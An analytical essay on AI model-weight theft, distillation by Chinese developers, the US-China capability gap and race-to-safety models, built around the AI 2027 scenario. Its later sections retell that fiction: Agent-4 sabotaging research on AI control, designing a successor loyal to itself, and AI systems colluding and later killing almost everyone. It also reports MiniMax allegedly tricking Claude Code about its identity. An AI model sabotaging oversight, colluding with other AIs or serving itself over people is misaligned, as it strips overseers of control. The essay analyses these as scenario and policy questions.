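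Ord argues more generally that chips limit the value of stolen weights. Since late 2024, developers have improved models' answers by letting them reason for longer, which takes more compute for each use. By his rule of thumb, a tenfold increase in the compute used for an answer helps about as much as a fivefold increase in training compute. A hundredfold increase would then help about as much as 25 times the training compute, but the same chips could run only a hundredth as many copies of the model. The thief has to supply the compute for every task, because it doesn't come with the weights.

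Ord concludes that stealing weights would become no more valuable over time if training stayed at the level of GPT-4 while the compute per answer grew a hundredfold. A thief who used the model as widely as its owner did would pay far more to run it than they had saved by not training it.

Ord calls this one of two possible directions. Developers can also use long reasoning during training. The model uses a lot of compute to solve a problem, and they train the next version to reach the same result directly, as OpenBrain does to build Agent-3. Much of the benefit is then in the weights, and the thief gets it without having to run the long reasoning. Anthropic's thousands of practice environments suggest that real training has moved at least partly in this direction, so Ord's first case probably understates what a stolen model is worth today.

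Dean expects the best models to become cheaper to run. In his scenario, AI finds more efficient designs that shrink the most capable model from the equivalent of 10 trillion parameters in early 2027 to 2 trillion by the end of the year. A thief would benefit only if it could steal the newer model or make the same discoveries.

The number of chips a thief needs depends on the purpose. Someone who wants a model to search for weaknesses in a few important computer systems may need only a handful of servers, so Aschenbrenner is nearly right that such a thief needs only the stolen file. Replacing the work of a whole industry requires many data centres, and automated research requires them for experiments as well as for running the model.

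China might overcome its chip shortage over several years if, as Aschenbrenner expected, it can build data centres faster than the United States. But in Dean's forecast, China's share of the world's AI compute stays at about 13% until the end of 2027, so any later increase would come too late to help DeepCent make full use of Agent-2.

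## How AI capability has reached competitors since 2024

In *AI 2027*, the fictional Chinese developer DeepCent would, without a stolen model, fall years behind in methods. Real Chinese developers have so far stayed roughly three to eight months behind the best American models on sale, depending on who measures the gap and how. American security agencies call distillation the core of these developers' strategy, while the Chinese government credits Chinese research. Helen Toner, interim head of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology at Georgetown University, thinks several other causes matter at least as much as distillation. None of these explanations relies on a stolen model.

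### The accusation of distillation

On 8 September 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They accuse six Chinese companies of training models on answers from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. The companies allegedly collected billions of tokens (word fragments) over millions of exchanges. The agencies say this was "likely with Chinese government awareness". The alleged government role is smaller than in *AI 2027*, where China's leaders order the theft of model weights.

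| Company | Period | What the agencies allege |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | Used Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok models to train R1 and V3 in reasoning, legal work and writing, among other things |
| Moonshot AI | Since at least mid-2025 | Drew on 18 American models, including GPT-4o for Kimi K2 and Claude Fable 5 for Kimi K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Used Claude models and GPT-5 to improve its Qwen models at programming and customer service |
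| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Used Claude and Gemini models to improve M2 at reasoning and programming |
| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Used nine Claude and GPT models to improve Step 4 at programming and at working as an agent |
| Z.AI | By mid-2026 | Collected billions of tokens from GPT-5.5 and also used Claude Opus |

American AI companies do not accept customers in China, so the six allegedly go through intermediaries. These include cloud providers and resellers whose systems hide who is asking, and "transfer stations", grey-market services that get round the geographic restrictions. The Chinese companies also buy premium subscriptions in bulk and share them among teams of developers. When an American company blocks one path, their software switches to another. The software also checks the quality of the answers, because a sudden drop could mean that the American company has noticed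 and is deliberately sending worse ones. According to the agencies, MiniMax tried to trick Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, into treating itself as a MiniMax product.

Some of the details are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek collected its data between late 2024 and mid-2025, but their list of its sources includes GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, which were released in August and September 2025, according to a table by Epoch AI. Claude 3.7, also on the list, came out a month after the first version of R1. DeepSeek could have used all of these models for later versions of its own, such as V3.2 from December 2025, so the list probably combines several campaigns. The list for Moonshot includes GPT-oss-20b, a small model whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems are reasons to be careful with the details, but they do little to weaken the general charge.

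The release dates limit how far the accusation about Kimi K3 can be true. Claude Fable 5 became available around 9 June 2026 and Moonshot released K3 on 16 July, which left about five weeks at most to collect Fable's answers and train on them. *Kimi K3 Reveals How A Giant Frontier AI Model Works* reports that K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, and Moonshot is unlikely to have started training a model that large so late. Any use of Fable's answers was therefore probably limited to the final stages of training. This fits Mowshowitz's impression in *On Kimi K3* that the model is "somewhat distilled" and closer to the leading American models in its later training than in its basic training.

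The Chinese government first replied directly to the charge against Moonshot on 27 July. In *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question* (2026), the Ministry of Commerce complained that the Americans were ignoring how soon Chinese models follow American ones. This is a good argument against the claim that Moonshot copied all of K3 from Fable 5, but not against the narrower claim, since five weeks is enough time to add new examples at the end of training. The ministry also said that many American companies had distilled Chinese models for their own research.

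China answered the September advisory within a day. Foreign Ministry spokesperson Mao Ning attributed the country's progress to "high-level technological self-reliance", as Chan (2026) reports in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.AI did not immediately respond to Chan's request for comment. The Commerce Ministry's longer reply, *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026), describes distillation as a neutral method that developers everywhere use. It calls the American companies' geographic restrictions unfair and threatens countermeasures if Washington acts against Chinese companies.

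The ministry denies that industrial-scale distillation took place and also defends distillation as normal. Both can be true, but neither reply addresses any of the models or campaigns the Americans named.

### How much of the progress distillation explains

Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*, says there is strong evidence that Chinese companies distill American models. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had each already reported it. But Toner, who was on OpenAI's board from 2021 to 2023, told the senators in April 2026 that distillation was "far from the only factor". It can speed up or replace some training steps, mostly by supplying data, but a company still needs to do the rest. Toner could not tell from public information how much distillation helped, and thought it unlikely to be even the main reason Chinese developers follow so closely.

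Toner gave other reasons, both legitimate and illegitimate. She said Chinese scientists are "genuinely innovative" and that it would be a mistake to base policy on the assumption that they only steal. She also warned that hackers and insiders could give Chinese companies access to models, methods, training data and chip designs.

The NSA, CISA and FBI published their advisory nearly five months later and presumably had secret intelligence, so they may know things that Toner did not. But they infer the importance of distillation from the "sheer scale" and sophistication of the campaigns. The scale and sophistication show that the companies consider the answers worth having, but not how much worse their models would be without them. A company may send millions of requests simply because they are cheap.

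The quantities are also small compared with the rest of a model's training data. Toner describes the text collections behind frontier models as several trillion words long, so ten billion tokens would be well under 1% of one. A small amount of good material can still improve a model substantially late in training, as the worked solutions did in *The Distillation Game*. Answers from American models may therefore have helped Chinese models a lot at that stage while contributing almost nothing to their pretraining.

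Kimi K3's uneven performance would fit that account. It beat both Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in tests of front-end coding (building what users see), according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). But British and American government evaluators found it "significantly below" the newest leading models at hacking, in *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that distillation may explain the gap. American companies try to stop their models from helping customers with attacks, so a distiller would collect many examples of good web pages and few of working exploits. Moonshot may also have cared more about web pages.

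Organizations other than the six companies also use distillation. Reuters and the Jamestown Foundation, an American think tank, reviewed more than 80 Chinese papers and patent applications and found that several institutions linked to the military had trained models on American models' answers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Report claims China is distilling U.S. frontier models* (2026). Distillation is well suited to making small models for particular tasks, so a military laboratory that needs one has little reason to steal several terabytes of weights.

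### How far behind the followers are

The most recent measurement, from 3 December 2026, is in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026). Raschka looked up when a closed model on sale had first matched the best open-weight model's score on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. The best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337. Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level 93 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5.2 now led with 368. The best American open model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

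Most other estimates are larger. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists several measurements, including one of hacking ability.

| Source | Period | Which models | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | January 2023 to October 2025 | Best open models | 3 on average |
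| Epoch AI | Since 2023 | Best Chinese models | 7 on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Digital Watch, on CAISI's test | April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8 |
| Epoch AI | January to May 2026 | Best open models | 4 on average, or 6 by a stricter rule |
| Epoch AI | October 2026 | Best open model, at hacking | 6 to 7 |
| Raschka | December 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 3 |

Much of the disagreement comes from different definitions of catching up. Epoch AI estimated a gap of four months by treating an open model as level with an older closed one unless the closed model was better by a statistically significant margin. When the open model had to score higher, the gap was six months. Raschka used this stricter rule and found a gap half as long, but with a different index and a newer model. His result also depends on the date of measurement, because the gap grows until someone releases a better open model. Kimi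 K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when it came out on 4 November.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 tests and finds a lag of four to six months where the questions are public and eight to ten months where they are private. Developers can train a model to do well on questions they have seen, and makers of open models may do this more, so the true gap is probably larger than 93 days. All of these figures also exclude unreleased models, such as Anthropic's stronger internal model.

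Followers appear to have stayed in the race. By Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind the leading models at its release in 2024, DeepSeek-R1 was 130 days behind in early 2025, and Kimi K3 was 95 days behind in the summer of 2026. Alexander had expected open models to stay one or two years behind. Mowshowitz, who put Kimi K3 at least four months behind and probably six, points out that "the months are denser now", because a gap of the same length contains more progress as progress speeds up.

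### Open models and falling prices

Axios reported in July that American politicians and AI executives had taken comfort in the belief that China was six to 12 months behind. Kimi K3 undermined this belief, partly because Moonshot, its Chinese developer, planned to publish the model's weights eleven days after release. In the theft plot, capability moves secretly from the United States to China, whereas Moonshot made K3 available to everyone. K3 ranked ahead of Claude Opus 4.8, Anthropic's flagship until June, in one popular comparison of text answers, and cost 40% less to use.

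American companies also benefit from Chinese open models. According to China's Ministry of Commerce, nearly 200 American start-ups asked their government not to cut off their access. American companies that want to run the best open model on their own machines currently have to use a Chinese one, because Amazon's Ergo is about three months behind Kimi K3.1 Pro.

Open release also spreads abilities that worry security experts. In October, Epoch AI had Z.AI's open model GLM-5.3 study security fixes for the Firefox browser that Mozilla had published but not yet delivered to users. The model turned them into working attacks for six versions of the browser, at roughly $1,000 each. On Epoch AI's index of hacking ability, GLM-5.3 matches the leading closed models of six to seven months earlier, around the spring of 2026, when Anthropic's Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 made some of the largest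 jumps in hacking that the UK AI Security Institute had seen. GLM-5.3 may still fall short of both, but its performance suggests that a state wanting Mythos for its hacking in April could have got much of the same ability, legally and for free, by waiting about half a year.

AI capabilities also get cheaper with time. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch et al., 2025) estimates that the price of a given level of performance falls five- to tenfold a year. Epoch AI's September 2026 estimate, in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, is higher, at about 13-fold. At that rate, the price of a task falls by a factor of 1.9 in three months and 3.6 in six. A thief who steals a model today also takes on today's running costs. Six months later, an equally good new model could do the same work for less than a third of the price, and the thief would be better off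 switching to it.

These are prices for using models, so their fall reflects thinner profit margins as well as better technology. It is still consistent with Epoch AI's August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year. If a capability will still be useful a year later, a competitor gains little by stealing it instead of waiting.

### Original research in China

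Independent replication is hard to prove from a finished model, but Chinese companies publish some of their methods, such as DeepSeek's memory-saving technique. A competitor that only copied would have few original methods to publish.

DeepSeek-R1 is probably the best-known case of catching up. Raschka's count of 130 days starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released a preview of o1, the first prominent reasoning model. OpenAI showed customers only summaries of o1's reasoning, which made its output less useful for training a model that needed to see the steps. DeepSeek described how it trained R1, largely by rewarding correct answers to problems that a computer could check. The agencies say that answers from American models went into R1 as well. Even if they did, the published method was more than a cover story, because other developers could apply it without any such answers.

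When CAISI evaluated Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, it noted "growing depth" in China's AI sector, with more and more companies near the front. If one company had a stolen model, it would probably pull away from its domestic competitors, unless the state shared the model with them. Instead, the lead among Chinese models has changed hands several times. Widespread distillation would produce the same pattern as widespread skill at developing models, though, because several companies can buy outputs from the same model and train on them.

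Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, from January 2026, took 5.8 × 10^24 operations to train, and GPT-5, from August 2025, took 6.6 × 10^25. The two models score 148 and 150 on Epoch's index, so Moonshot nearly matched GPT-5 less than six months later with about an eleventh of the computation. If better methods reduce the computation needed by a factor of six a year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, they would account for a factor of 2.3 of that elevenfold difference.

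That leaves a factor of almost five to explain. Distillation could account for some of it, as could Moonshot's own improvements or the general ease of repeating what someone else has shown to be possible. Epoch describes its GPT-5 figure as speculative, so part of the difference may not exist. Still, the comparison casts doubt on the idea that Chinese developers need as much compute as the leader to reach the leader's level half a year later.

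DeepSeek's well-known low budget is also disputed. The agencies call the published $5.6 million for training V3 misleading because it leaves out the true cost of the data that DeepSeek got through distillation. DeepSeek had said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research and experiments. By both accounts, V3 cost more than $5.6 million in total.

### Thefts and leaks on record

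Toner calls weights the "crown jewels" of AI companies and describes their theft as difficult but possible. In her testimony to a Senate hearing on Chinese theft, she gave three examples of thefts that had already happened, none involving weights. The accusation in the American security services' September warning concerns distillation. Neither source reports a state stealing the weights of a closed frontier model, although these are where one would most expect to hear of a confirmed case.

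Toner's best-documented example is the Google engineer Linwei Ding, who in January 2026 became the first person convicted on AI-related charges under the Economic Espionage Act. Much of the information he took was about TPUs, Google's AI chips. The theft was proven and was for China's benefit, but it was very different from the theft of weights in *AI 2027*. Toner notes that chip designs are of limited use to anyone without access to the most advanced factories, nearly all of which the Taiwanese company TSMC runs. Someone who stole weights could use them on chips they already had.

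In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal message channels and took information about how the company develops its technology. Toner does not connect the break-in to a state. Aschenbrenner expected algorithmic secrets like these to be stolen first. Because researchers discuss ideas in messages and keep weights somewhere else, a company can lose its methods without losing a model.

The third theft was at Mercor, which supplies training data to leading American developers. In April 2026, hackers took four terabytes from it, much of which could probably help to train advanced models. Toner puts the weights of a leading model at several terabytes, so the hackers took roughly as much data as a model contains. A supplier is presumably easier to rob than OpenAI or Anthropic, but the case weakens the hope that a file of this size is too big to steal. The scenarios leave out theft from suppliers,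 which hold the training examples for several competing models.

Complete models have leaked too, though not through any known state operation. In early 2023, Meta gave the weights of its first LLaMA model to selected researchers, and within about a week somebody had put them on a file-sharing network. In January 2024, a model by the French company Mistral appeared online. Mistral's chief executive blamed an overenthusiastic employee of a customer with early access. In both cases, the company had already shared the weights outside the company. Anyone could download them after the leak, so neither leak gave one rival a secret advantage. Both companies later published other models deliberately.

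### Two readings of the record

One way to read these events is that theft was the wrong route to build the plot around. Real Chinese developers have used distillation, published methods and their own research to stay about as close to the leader as DeepCent is before it steals Agent-2. If these routes keep working, China does not need a risky operation that it might be able to carry out only once.

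The other reading is that theft has not been worth the trouble yet. So far, rivals have mostly followed models that they could buy access to. They cannot do this with a model that its maker withholds and uses to automate research, and a six-month delay could then put them at a serious disadvantage. On this view, events since 2024 are weak evidence about the plot. Its decisive theft takes place in February 2027, or around September at the slower pace of real progress, so the lack of a theft by December 2026 does not count against it.

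Each reading seems partly right. The record is strong evidence against the claim that China has kept up through theft so far, and against the expectation that open models would fall far behind. It is much weaker evidence about a world in which AI does most of the research. AI already speeds up Anthropic's work by a factor of about two, and the gap has not clearly widened so far, but the scenario assumes that research runs at 25 times its normal pace.

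An undetected theft would leave no public record, but the evidence still limits what it could have achieved. Epoch AI finds that American companies have developed every frontier model since 2023 and that Chinese models have always been at least four months behind. A company that had stolen a current American model could have offered an equally good one immediately. The six accused companies also kept buying access to Claude and GPT through the grey market, which would make little sense if they already had the weights. Chinese intelligence might have a model and share it with nobody, but then Chinese industry has not benefited from the theft as DeepCent does in AI 2027.

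Many of the best Chinese models have open weights, so American companies can compare those weights with their own. The comparison would probably reveal a model that had been copied and lightly retrained. A thief could avoid detection by keeping the stolen model private and training a new one on its answers. To outsiders, the new model would look like the result of very successful distillation.

Better evidence could come from models that their makers never sell. Suppose a leading company keeps a model in-house for a year, so rivals can't reach it through customer accounts. If Chinese developers still match it within six months, replication is enough and the theft plot is wrong about how capability spreads. If they fall further behind, the conditions for the second reading are met. A sudden jump to the withheld model's level, without the experiments and computing time that such a jump normally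 takes, would then point to theft of the weights or of the methods behind them. Investigators would need access logs, a defector or the rival's own files to tell which was stolen.

The crackdown on distillation offers another test. If American companies block most of it and Chinese models fall from three or six months behind to more than a year, the agencies were right to call distillation the core of the strategy. If the gap hardly changes, that would support Toner. The result would be clearest if the supply of chips stayed the same, but that is unlikely while Washington is also tightening export controls.

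## How a theft changes the race

In *AI 2027*, the stolen weights bring DeepCent to within about two months of OpenBrain. This small gap becomes the main argument for continuing to use Agent-4, which OpenBrain's safety team suspects of working against the company. The theft therefore adds to the danger both by giving China a powerful model and by giving the Americans a reason to take risks with theirs.

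### From the theft to the vote on Agent-4

In *AI 2027*, the United States retaliates for the theft with cyberattacks on DeepCent, but they do no serious immediate damage. By February 2027, China has 40% of its AI compute in a special zone beside the Tianwan nuclear power plant. DeepCent has cut the site off from outside networks and restricted the flow of information within it. Both governments then move military forces around Taiwan to show that they are serious.

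By August, American defence officials are asking whether a six-month lead in AI could leave an opponent blind and defenceless. The White House tightens chip export controls and asks the Pentagon for a plan to attack Chinese data centres. China's leaders also expect small differences in AI to become large differences in military power, and they have much less compute. They approach American diplomats about an arms control treaty, without success. The Americans have also considered such a treaty, but most officials would rather extend their lead.

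In September, OpenBrain's safety team finds signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging research on keeping AI under control. The team wants to stop using Agent-4 and have the older Agent-3 design a more transparent successor. The company's leaders are interested, but the evidence is circumstantial and DeepCent is "just two months behind". In October, after a whistleblower has made the suspicions public, opponents of a pause raise the same concern about DeepCent before a committee of company and government representatives. They say a pause would sacrifice the American lead unless the United States could sabotage the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiate a last-minute treaty.

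The two endings of *AI 2027* differ in how this committee votes. It votes six to four to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and six to four to slow down in the slowdown ending, so two members changing their votes would turn one ending into the other.

In the race ending, OpenBrain makes quick fixes that only hide the problem. Agent-4 designs a successor, Agent-5, that is loyal to Agent-4 instead of to people. By November DeepCent is three months behind, and China's General Secretary offers unprecedented concessions in exchange for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders argue to the President that they shouldn't stop when they are winning, and he agrees. The two countries' AI systems later make a deal with each other, and in 2030 their joint successor kills almost everyone.

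In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain shuts Agent-4 down and trains Safer-1, a weaker model whose reasoning people can read. Safer-1 makes research 20 times as fast, compared with 70 times for Agent-4. In January 2028 OpenBrain has Safer-2, which has the right goals and is about as capable as Agent-4 was in October. Making the model safe has set OpenBrain back about three months, which is more than its lead, and DeepCent catches up by December. To make up for this, the President shuts down the projects of OpenBrain's American competitors and sells OpenBrain most of their compute. OpenBrain then has five times as much compute as DeepCent and slowly pulls ahead again.

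Without the theft, DeepCent would have been about seven months behind, by the earlier calculation from Dean's figures. OpenBrain could have spent the same three months on safety work and still been four months ahead, so the main argument against a pause would have been much weaker. The committee might still have voted the same way. In the race ending, OpenBrain's leaders become less willing to stop even as their lead grows from two months to three.

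The theft also speeds up a second dangerous project. In the slowdown ending, DeepCent knows what happened with Agent-4 and suspects that its own model has the same problem, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. It has even less expertise in AI safety than OpenBrain had, and settles for a quick method that does not work. Its next model later betrays the Chinese government.

All of this would probably take longer in reality. Lifland and Kokotajlo calculate that at 65% of the scenario's pace, the period from full automation of programming to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029 instead of fitting into 2027. That would give diplomats more time, but it would not necessarily make a pause easier, because the safety work would presumably take longer too.

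### How much sabotage achieves

After the theft, both countries try to slow each other's research with cyberattacks. Dean estimates what share of a developer's research multiplier the other side's attacks take away.

| | Dec 2026 | Apr 2027 | Aug 2027 | Dec 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepCent, slowed by American attacks | 2% | 3% | 10% | 40% |
| OpenBrain, slowed by Chinese attacks | 1% | 2% | 3% | 5% |

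Without sabotage, DeepCent's multiplier in December 2027 would therefore have been 333 instead of 200, and OpenBrain's would have been 1,053 instead of 1,000. A footnote in Dean's supplement applies the 10% for August to OpenBrain, but his main text confirms that DeepCent has the larger losses.

Dean expects the attackers to work covertly at first, because a hidden fault can disrupt a project for weeks or months, and to care less about being noticed as tensions rise. The United States does more damage because its AI is better at hacking. In Dean's second poll, the average answer was that sabotage would add a month to the American lead within three months once American AI could handle hacking tasks 23 times as long as those China's AI could handle. Dean's forecast gives OpenBrain a fourfold advantage in August and a fiftyfold one in December. The 40% is therefore roughly consistent with the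 poll, though the poll was small and asked about a kind of conflict nobody has seen.

Even a 40% slowdown from American sabotage adds little to DeepCent's lag. Removing the sabotage from the earlier calculation shortens the lag by about four days in August and two weeks in December. OpenBrain's research is so fast by then that it needs only days to make the progress DeepCent lost. The theft, by contrast, brought DeepCent almost six months closer to OpenBrain. Retaliatory sabotage cannot undo a successful theft, which may be why the officials in the story see the Pentagon's plans to attack data centres as necessary.

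### Whether a lead buys safety

Aschenbrenner argued in *Situational Awareness* that the size of the lead would matter even if the United States finished first. A lead of one to two years would give it a reasonable margin to make superintelligence safe and get through the unstable period around its arrival. He saw "no room at all to get safety right" with a lead of one to two months. A theft that cut a long lead to a short one would therefore be a safety problem as well as a military one.

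Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already studied this trade-off in *Racing to the Precipice*, first published in 2013. In their model, several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, drawn at random between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest value of c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI avoids disaster with probability s.

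Each team values its own safe victory at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe victory at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 0, a team does not mind who wins. If e is 1, losing to a rival is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the runner-up can win only by choosing a level below s − Δ, so its best result from winning is about s − Δ. If it lets the leader win, it gets s(1 − e). The leader can therefore raise its safety until these values are equal, which gives s = Δ/e, with a maximum of 1, so it takes full precautions only if its lead is at least as large as the enmity e.

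Converting the model's unit of capability into time makes the model easier to compare with Aschenbrenner's claim. Full precautions use up one unit, so Δ is the lead divided by the delay that full precautions would cause. At full enmity, the chance of avoiding disaster is then as follows.

| Lead over the nearest rival | Full precautions take 3 months | Full precautions take 12 months | Full precautions take 24 months |
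|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 33% | 8% | 4% |
| 2 months | 67% | 17% | 8% |
| 7 months | 100% | 58% | 29% |
| 12 months | 100% | 100% | 50% |
| 24 months | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The theft in *AI 2027* cuts OpenBrain's lead from about seven months to two. If full precautions take three months, as in the slowdown ending, the chance of avoiding disaster falls from 100% to 67%. If they take a year, it falls from 58% to 17%. Aschenbrenner's contrast between short and long leads fits the middle column of the table best. He would be too pessimistic about short leads if safety took only a few weeks, and too optimistic about long ones if it took decades. Halving the enmity doubles every figure in the table, up to 100%, so better relations can reduce the risk as much as a longer lead.

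These percentages only illustrate the argument. The model assumes that risk falls in proportion to the time spent on precautions, and nobody knows how long full precautions would take. AI could also speed up safety research, so that more gets done in a month in 2027 than in a month in 2024. But developers can rely on that help only if they can trust the AI that provides it, and it is doubtful that they can trust Agent-4.

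In the model, the relevant lead is the one over the nearest rival, whatever that rival's country. In *AI 2027*, the closest American competitors are three to nine months behind, so DeepCent becomes the nearest rival after the theft. In Veld's version, two American companies are only a month behind, so a Chinese theft would hardly change the leader's room for caution. However, enmity is probably lower between American companies than between American and Chinese ones, and one government can impose a pause on all the American companies.

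### What rivals know about each other

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that information about capabilities tends to make the race more dangerous. In their model, if no team knows any capability, including its own, each of n teams chooses s = μ/(ne), up to a maximum of 1. If each team knows only its own capability, it chooses s = c/(1 + (n − 1)e). If all capabilities are public, the leader chooses Δ/e, as before.

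With two teams, full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows the exact gap in capabilities knows how small a cut in safety would win the race. Without that knowledge, it has less reason to make the cut, because the cut will probably make no difference. In other cases, public knowledge of capabilities lowers the risk. With an enmity of one half and capabilities between 0 and 1, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capabilities and 42% if capabilities are public.

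Espionage can reveal how advanced a rival's AI is even when nobody steals a model. In *AI 2027*, China's spies know what Agent-2 can do, and American officials know that DeepCent is two months behind. Detecting a theft of weights is especially informative, because the victim then knows exactly which model its rival has.

Suppose full precautions take a year and the leader thinks it is seven months ahead, but a theft it has not noticed has cut its lead to two. At full enmity, the leader chooses a safety level of 58%. The thief can win with any level below about 42%, which is still much higher than the 17% the leader would choose if it knew about the theft. In this version of the model, an unnoticed theft is less dangerous for the world than a noticed one, but the thief wins the race. Participants in Dean's second poll thought a theft was about as likely as not to be discovered promptly.

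### How the other routes affect the race

In this model, a small lead has the same effect on the leader's safety level however the rival caught up. In reality, Chinese developers are three to eight months behind, with no known theft of weights. That gap is between Aschenbrenner's two cases and already far shorter than the lead of one to two years he wanted. Theft and other ways of catching up differ more in how many competitors they create and how governments respond.

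The theft in *AI 2027* is sudden, helps one rival and leaves clear evidence of who ordered it, so the American government has a reason to act at once. A treaty also becomes harder to justify, because signing one would mean trusting a country that has just stolen America's best model. An agreement can still follow a theft. In 2015 the United States discovered that hackers had taken the security clearance files of about 22 million people, and American officials suspected China. A few months later, Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would support hacking for commercial gain. The agreement did not cover spying on governments, and American officials later accused China of breaking it.

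Open release can add dozens of competitors on the same day. In the race model, more teams make a close race more likely. With full enmity, public information and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average risk rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five and 91% with ten. These figures overstate the danger of publishing an older model, since the leader keeps its lead over everyone who downloads it. Open release involves no break-in, so there is little to retaliate against. But an agreement among everyone who could use the released model would need far more members than one between the United States and China.

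Independent replication also adds competitors, but usually more slowly. A rival that catches up through its own research gives the leader no single event to respond to and no legitimate reason to attack, so diplomats have more time and fewer grievances to deal with. But a government whose developers are steadily catching up may see little reason to accept a limit that would keep them in second place.

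Distillation is closer to theft, since the leader can often identify who did it. The American response to the alleged Chinese campaigns has so far been mainly blocked accounts, public accusations and economic pressure, with no publicly known attempt to sabotage a Chinese developer. The theft in *AI 2027* is more provocative, because a government orders it and the stolen model is good at hacking. But the milder response to distillation suggests that troop movements around Taiwan are not the only plausible reaction to a theft.

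### The case against a secure lead

Aschenbrenner's argument assumes that the leader would spend its extra time on safety. In the formal model it always does, because the winner gains nothing by finishing earlier than it has to. A real company would gain revenue from finishing sooner, and its government might gain military power. Both endings of *AI 2027* show Americans using an advantage to push ahead. In the race ending, they refuse China's offer of a pause. In the slowdown ending, they have a safer model and five times as much compute, and the President chooses a strategy called "We win, they lose" over an immediate compromise.

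A large lead can also frighten the country that is behind. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argues that a state's rivals would sabotage its AI project to keep it from gaining control of superintelligence. They would begin with espionage and hacking and, if necessary, go as far as attacking data centres. Since each side could do this to the other, neither could safely try to dominate. The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of nuclear strategy.

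They think such deterrence could be stable if governments told each other in advance how they would respond to a dangerous project, built data centres far from cities and allowed some insight into what happens inside them. Rivals would also share an interest in keeping dangerous AI from terrorists, whom the threat of sabotage does not deter in the same way.

If they are right, a theft could make war less likely by narrowing the gap. The atomic spy Theodore Hall later said he had feared an American monopoly on the bomb. China's leaders in *AI 2027* already discuss action against Taiwan when they are two months behind, and a seven-month gap might have made them more desperate. But the same theft could also increase the danger of an AI disaster.

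Dean's figures raise a problem for deterrence through hacking. China has the stronger reason to stop its rival, but it can slow OpenBrain by only 5% in December 2027 because its AI is worse at hacking. Dean also tentatively expects defence to gain the advantage over hacking through 2028. China would then have to threaten physical attacks, which are far more likely to start a war. Better security prevents theft, but it also makes it harder for rivals to see what a project is doing and to stop it without violence.

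### AI 2040 and the choice to give up the lead

*AI 2040*, published in July 2026 by AI Futures Project, the team behind *AI 2027*, later proposed a different way to gain time. It is a recommendation in the form of a story in which the United States and China agree to limit AI development, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. Larsen, a co-author, wants the transition to take "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year", according to Axios' *First look* (2026).

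The AI Futures Project's plan relies on a shared limit to provide time for safety work, so no country needs to be ahead. It wants all AI research to become public and dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. The two countries also deliberately enter "mutually assured compute destruction", an idea much like MAIM, in which each side can threaten the other's chips if the other breaks the agreement.

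Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) explains how the agreement would work without trust. Alexander contributed some of the plan's writing, but the opinions in this piece are his own. The two governments first take joint control of the supply of new AI chips, which is feasible because few companies can make them. They then use sales records to track down existing chips and move them to data centres that both sides can inspect. The plan estimates that this would find 98.5% of the chips. Equipment in the data centres shows each government what the other is running, and developers in both countries work under the same rising limit on capabilities.

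Theft of methods hardly matters in this world, because anyone can read the research. Weights are still closely guarded. The data centres' outside connections are so slow that copying a model over the network would take decades, and guards search people for storage devices. These barriers are partly meant to keep the AI systems in, because researchers do not yet fully trust them. China would have little need to steal a model to catch up, because developers make the models available worldwide.

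Weight theft remains dangerous in *AI 2040*, but mainly as a way to cheat on an agreement. The plan assumes that China might hide the remaining 1.5% of chips and use them for a secret military AI project. *AI 2040* calculates that this project would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, because it would have the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while the world has some 200 million in early 2029. A stolen model would let the project skip most of its training and could shorten that decade considerably, although it would still lack chips for experiments.

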